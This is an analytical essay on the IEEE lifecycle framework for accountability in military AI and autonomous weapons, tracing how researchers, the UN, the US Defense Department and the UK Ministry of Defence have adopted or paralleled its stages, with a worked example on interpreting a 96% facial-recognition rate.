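Humanitarian law puts its duties on the people who plan and carry out an attack, and they have to judge that attack in its actual circumstances. The Red Cross therefore wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, duration, area and situation, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene in time. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that meaningful human control should leave a human user legally and morally responsible for the effects of an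 attack.

Some of the lifecycle literature gives grounds for this worry, because a government that wanted to remove people from the decision could quote it. Walker-Munro and Assaad write that their model makes it irrelevant for militaries to scrutinise the human role in a decision cycle, because an inquiry would concentrate on safeguards. Conn and Bode want training good enough that operators can reasonably be accountable even when they have no direct control in a particular use of force.

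Walker-Munro and Assaad's list of duties also requires that a human decision-maker be able to intervene at any time during deployment. Conn and Bode insist that political and military leaders remain accountable for the use of force, and want testers to flag any system that turns its users into "button pushers". The Red Cross wants rules on design as well as use, because people can intervene in time only if a designer has provided the means. Responsibility for early decisions is compatible with human control in an attack as long as those decisions count as a condition for that control and never as a replacement for it. It would have been safer for Conn and Bode to say this outright, but they close by proposing to "move on" from asking whether human control exists to asking what it looks like across the lifecycle.

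### From a record to a consequence

DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability, which requires a human to answer for the consequences. The 2024 framework encourages records that extend traceability from the system to the people who made the decisions, but only a law, a contract or a disciplinary code can impose a penalty.

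Even a good record may never reach a court. Walker-Munro and Assaad admit that their model can do little about trade secrets, military secrecy or programs whose workings a judge can't follow. They suggest giving courts stronger powers of inquiry and teaching lawyers about AI.

In the artillery case, a complete record would show that the ministry required a lock, the seller made it optional and an official signed for the system anyway. If the contract specified the lock, the ministry could claim against the seller. If the country had a chain-of-responsibility law, a prosecutor could ask whether the official could reasonably have checked. Without such a contract term or law, the seller would keep the money, though the record could still help the next official avoid the same mistake.

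## Who has used the framework, and what did they change?

Most users of the framework are researchers writing about policy, and they have kept the stages that suited their purpose. Two of the earliest uses were policy notes published in May 2025 by experts advising the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government launched at the first REAIM summit. The notes give the experts' own views, not the commission's.

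### A database of autonomous capabilities

Designers can add autonomous capabilities to almost any weapon, so Conn and colleagues propose tracking the capabilities themselves in two kinds of database.

The first would be public and international, with four entries for each capability: a name and technical description, the intended uses, the programming techniques and the known risks. The second would cover a single defence system, and its developers would keep it, probably in secret. It would repeat the four entries for that system and add its internal components, such as code and sensors, and its external ones, such as networks and users' inputs. The last five entries would cover stages of the system's life: design, research and development; procurement, acquisition and manufacturing; testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV); human training; and tactical deployment. For each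 stage, the developers would write down the risks and what people working on it should watch for.

Five of the nine stages therefore remain, with manufacturing added to one of them. The stage before development, the political stage, operational command and the final review are gone. The question of why anyone should build the system now comes under design, though it would be better asked before design begins.

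In return, assessors get a closer look at the parts of a system and how they affect one another. Facial recognition has different uses on a drone with sophisticated navigation than on a fixed camera. On the drone, Conn and colleagues write, it might help to target a terrorist, or help a dictator to terrorise citizens. An assessor who rated facial recognition and navigation separately could miss these uses.

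Conn and colleagues intend the private database to track the human decision-makers at each stage, but surprisingly, none of its eleven entries is for a name. An investigator could read what the testers should have watched for, but not who they were. Names would be easy to add, and Conn and colleagues call their list a starting point.

The public database has a harder problem, because it depends on governments and developers voluntarily sharing what they learn. A government that finds a weakness in its own targeting software has good reason not to report it. Civil aviation, which Conn and colleagues take as a model, has regulators who can demand such reports.

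### Facial recognition and the 96% rate

Conn and colleagues complete an entry on facial recognition in both databases. The public entry describes three ways to use it for targeting. In authentication, a weapon fires only if a face belongs to one particular person. In identification, it looks for a wanted person in a public place. In classification, it targets everyone with some characteristic, such as wearing glasses.

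The private entry follows an automated targeting system through the five stages. Designers have to ask whether the training data covers enough different people. Procurement officials may negotiate different requirements, and the resulting alterations can make the system vulnerable. Testers ask whether the system can handle disguises, and whether its reference pictures come from military files or social networks. Trainers prepare operators for cases where they are unsure who someone is but the system gives a clear answer. In the field, a person decides to attack before the system recognises the target's face, which assumes that nothing important changes in between.

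One of the testers' questions is what exactly a recognition rate of 96% means. Conn and colleagues don't answer it, but a calculation with invented numbers shows why they ask.

Suppose a drone scans 10,000 faces in a city, and 10 of them belong to people on a target list. Suppose also that "96%" means the software flags 96% of the people on the list and ignores 96% of everybody else.

- **People on the list:** 0.96 × 10 = 9.6, so it flags about 10.
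- **Everybody else:** 0.04 × 9,990 = 399.6, so it flags about 400.

Only about 2% of the alerts are correct. If the same software scanned a group in which half the people were on the list, 96% of its alerts would be correct.

The seller might instead mean that 96% of all the software's answers are right. In the city, a program that never flagged anybody would be correct for 9,990 people out of 10,000, or 99.9%, but would find none of the targets.

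Even if better software wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of the people who aren't on the list, it would still produce about 10 false alerts, roughly as many as the correct ones. Engineers can reduce false alerts further by requiring a closer match, but the software will then miss more people who are on the list. To set the match threshold well, they need to know roughly how many bystanders the system will scan.

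This is a good argument for the framework's transfers of knowledge between stages. A tester may understand the 96%, but a commander who receives the figure without the test conditions can easily take it to mean that 96 of every 100 people the weapon attacks will be the right ones.

### Four stages for engineers

Assaad and Hepworth wanted a version for the technical side of a project. They reduced the nine stages to four (plan, design, develop and deploy) and kept three of the five ongoing activities. Testing became part of the development stage, and training remained an activity. They removed procurement, political considerations and the final review, but included maintenance and upgrades under deployment.

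Assaad and Hepworth also changed the IEEE group's wording of the legal activity from legal, ethical and policy concerns to legal, regulatory and policy requirements. They leave out ethics because they consider it too broad and subjective to define in this context.

The result is much easier to use, with twelve boxes (four stages by three activities) instead of the original 45. Assaad and Hepworth fill in all twelve for their imaginary command-and-control system. They want somebody assigned to every task, and a record of the key decisions. They suggest that engineers can work to technical standards where no law exists yet. They add that once the system is in service, the team may have to recertify its AI model as the incoming data changes, and that each risk assessment should deal with a particular operating environment.

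But a team can meet every requirement and still overlook a concern that may be a reason to stop. The planners of a weapon that recognises faces, for example, could comply with every regulation without asking whether anybody should build it. The loss of procurement also matters, because the four-stage model has no obvious point at which to catch a dangerous purchase. In the artillery example, the danger began when an official bought software with an optional lock.

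Assaad and Hepworth also drop the transfer of responsibility, accountability and knowledge as a separate activity. This is odd in a paper that defines responsible AI by whether people's actions are traceable and accountable. Assigning a person to each task restores part of that transfer, but it doesn't ensure that each person tells the next one what they know.

The example shows where the review is missing. After an attack, the command system sends an autonomous reconnaissance team to check the result, then updates its own records. Assaad and Hepworth expect that comparing predicted and actual outcomes will increase confidence in the system. That confidence would be better justified if somebody outside the system had checked the evidence, since the same system proposed the attack.

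They write that the example demonstrates the effectiveness of their model, but it shows only that the model can be filled in, because nobody built or operated the system. Of these authors, Hepworth has the closest link to a real programme. He is a lieutenant colonel who directs the Australian Army's office for robotic and autonomous systems, but the paper doesn't report that the Army uses the model.

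### The same stages for other purposes

In *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2025) moved the emphasis from accountability to human agency. International initiatives had produced overlapping lists of non-binding principles, whose practical meaning still had to be worked out. The article sets out twelve technical, ethical, legal and strategic concerns at different stages of the lifecycle. Its main argument is that people must build in human agency from before development until the review after use, because they can't secure it only in the last steps before an attack.

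The IEEE framework covers the same span, but the article's argument doesn't depend on the framework's nine stages, and its abstract refers to lifecycle models in general without crediting IEEE. The journal published the article on 6 October 2025, the same day as the article in which Conn and Bode recommended the framework by name.

Shanahan stayed much closer to the framework's wording but moved furthest from its purpose, writing for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, to influence the 2025 National Defense Strategy. The nine stages are in the same order as IEEE's, with changes such as "human-machine integration" for "human-system integration". The first stage also has the same two parts, starting with general "legal, ethical, and related technical concerns". Shanahan's version leaves out IEEE's reference to the role of researchers and doesn't list the five ongoing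 activities, although the paper calls for repeated legal review and for risk controls throughout the lifecycle.

The match is too close to be a coincidence, but the wording alone can't show how it came about. Shanahan might have used the white paper, contributed to it or taken the stages from a third document.

Shanahan's paper presents the lifecycle approach as a way to gain a competitive advantage over China and Russia. Like Conn and Bode, Shanahan expects people to have less and less opportunity to intervene once autonomous systems are in use. Conn and Bode conclude that people who made earlier decisions should be answerable for them. Shanahan concludes that the Pentagon should prepare more thoroughly so that it can field these systems faster and on a larger scale, and writes that commanders "will be held responsible" for using them after approval. Shanahan therefore kept nearly all the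 stages but dropped accountability at each one.

Shanahan adds much that the IEEE stages don't mention, including flexible funding, faster purchases of commercial software and preparation for enemies who will try to deceive the AI. The additions are sensible for an army that expects to fight. They also show that people with very different views about how many autonomous weapons there should be can use the same list of stages.

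### The lifecycle at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (24 December 2024) lists eleven stages of its own. The table matches these stages, and those in the two shorter versions above, to the nearest IEEE stages.

| IEEE stage | Conn and colleagues (private database) | Assaad and Hepworth | UN General Assembly |
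|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before development | None | Plan | Pre-design |
| 2. Research and development | Design, research and development | Design, develop | Design, development |
| 3. Procurement and acquisition | Procurement, acquisition and manufacturing | None | Sale, procurement |
| 4. TEVV | TEVV | Part of develop | Evaluation, testing |
| 5. Considering the human | Human training | An ongoing activity | None |
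| 6. Political and strategic considerations | None | None | None |
| 7. Operational-level command and control | None | Deploy | Deployment, use, operation |
| 8. Tactical employment | Tactical deployment | Deploy | Deployment, use, operation |
| 9. Review, reuse and/or retire | None | None | Decommissioning |

All three lists omit the sixth stage, the political decision whether to use a finished system. Engineers may reasonably feel that this decision isn't their business. The omission is stranger for diplomats, although the same resolution includes escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among its concerns.

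The UN resolution's list of stages includes sale, which allows diplomats to discuss how AI might reach armed groups. But the resolution doesn't define the stages or specify who decides what at each. It also excludes civilian AI, so it is unclear whether it covers the commercial programmers whom the IEEE group included in its first stage. The resolution appeared less than three months after the white paper and doesn't mention it. "Lifecycle" was already a common word by then, so the similarities aren't evidence that the white paper influenced the resolution.

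Governments returned to the list in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. The agenda, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), gave the lifecycle three of the thirteen sessions. The first covered everything from pre-design to testing, particularly early decisions about data. The second covered deployment and use, including decision-support systems. The third covered sale, procurement, operation and decommissioning. The sessions followed the order of the resolution, but this put the discussion of buying a system after that of using it.

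Bode and Assaad were two of the seven speakers listed for these sessions. The agenda doesn't mention the IEEE framework, and neither do Bode's speaking notes, which cite the AutoPractices toolkit instead. Bode argued in the session that a sufficient capacity for human agency is emerging as a possible condition for complying with humanitarian law, and cited as evidence the measures on human judgement and control in the draft text under negotiation in the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. The framework's ideas may have reached the diplomats through the toolkit, which uses the framework's stages, but the diplomats wouldn't necessarily have known where the stages came from.

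It is also uncertain how far the UN process will go. The United States voted for the 2024 resolution, but in 2025 it joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against a similar one, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation warned of a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's commentary *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes the June meeting as a possible step towards a permanent forum, but says the great powers' reluctance is likely to make this difficult.

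### Rules that officials have to follow

The US Department of Defense already has binding rules on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, explains in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the January 2023 update was the first major change since 2012. Senior officials must review weapons covered by the directive before formal development and again before the armed forces field them.

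The officials who conduct the two reviews can refuse approval. The IEEE framework has nine stages, so its readers have many more points at which to ask questions, but it gives them no new power to stop anything.

The directive also covers less, since it applies to weapons and not to software that only recommends targets. Most semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for the rest when there is an urgent military need. Shanahan suggests building a full lifecycle framework on the two mandatory reviews. This seems the most realistic way to make something like the IEEE stages binding in the United States, because the officials and the procedure already exist.

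Britain's rules are broader. The Ministry of Defence issued the first part of JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024, a month after the IEEE paper. It covers the whole lifecycle of AI throughout British defence, including systems that aren't weapons. Defence organisations must also appoint senior officers for responsible AI. A British project manager therefore already has a lifecycle to follow and somebody to report to, and may see little need for the IEEE's voluntary framework.

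Each set of rules binds only the government that wrote it, and that government can change it. The IEEE framework at least offers people in different countries and companies a common list. This would be useful when several countries develop a system together, if they agreed to use the list.

### The evidence on adoption

None of these works names a defence ministry, company or procurement office that has applied the framework to a real system, or measures whether it leads to better decisions, clearer records or fewer accidents. A ministry could be using it without saying so, since much work on autonomous defence systems is secret. But the public record consists of proposals and hypothetical examples, with no evidence yet that the framework works in practice.

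The framework also has few users, and two of them, Conn and Bode, helped to write it. They also wrote the article that recommends its adoption, and both worked on the AutoPractices project. Conn co-wrote the database proposal, and Bode co-wrote the article on the twelve concerns.

The developers' own use of the framework can't show that outsiders find it helpful. Assaad and Hepworth's paper is better evidence, because they adapted the framework to their own needs and neither Conn nor Bode was a co-author. However, Assaad was writing the database proposal with Conn at about the same time. Shanahan's near-copy could be the strongest sign of wider interest, if he got the stages from outside the group.
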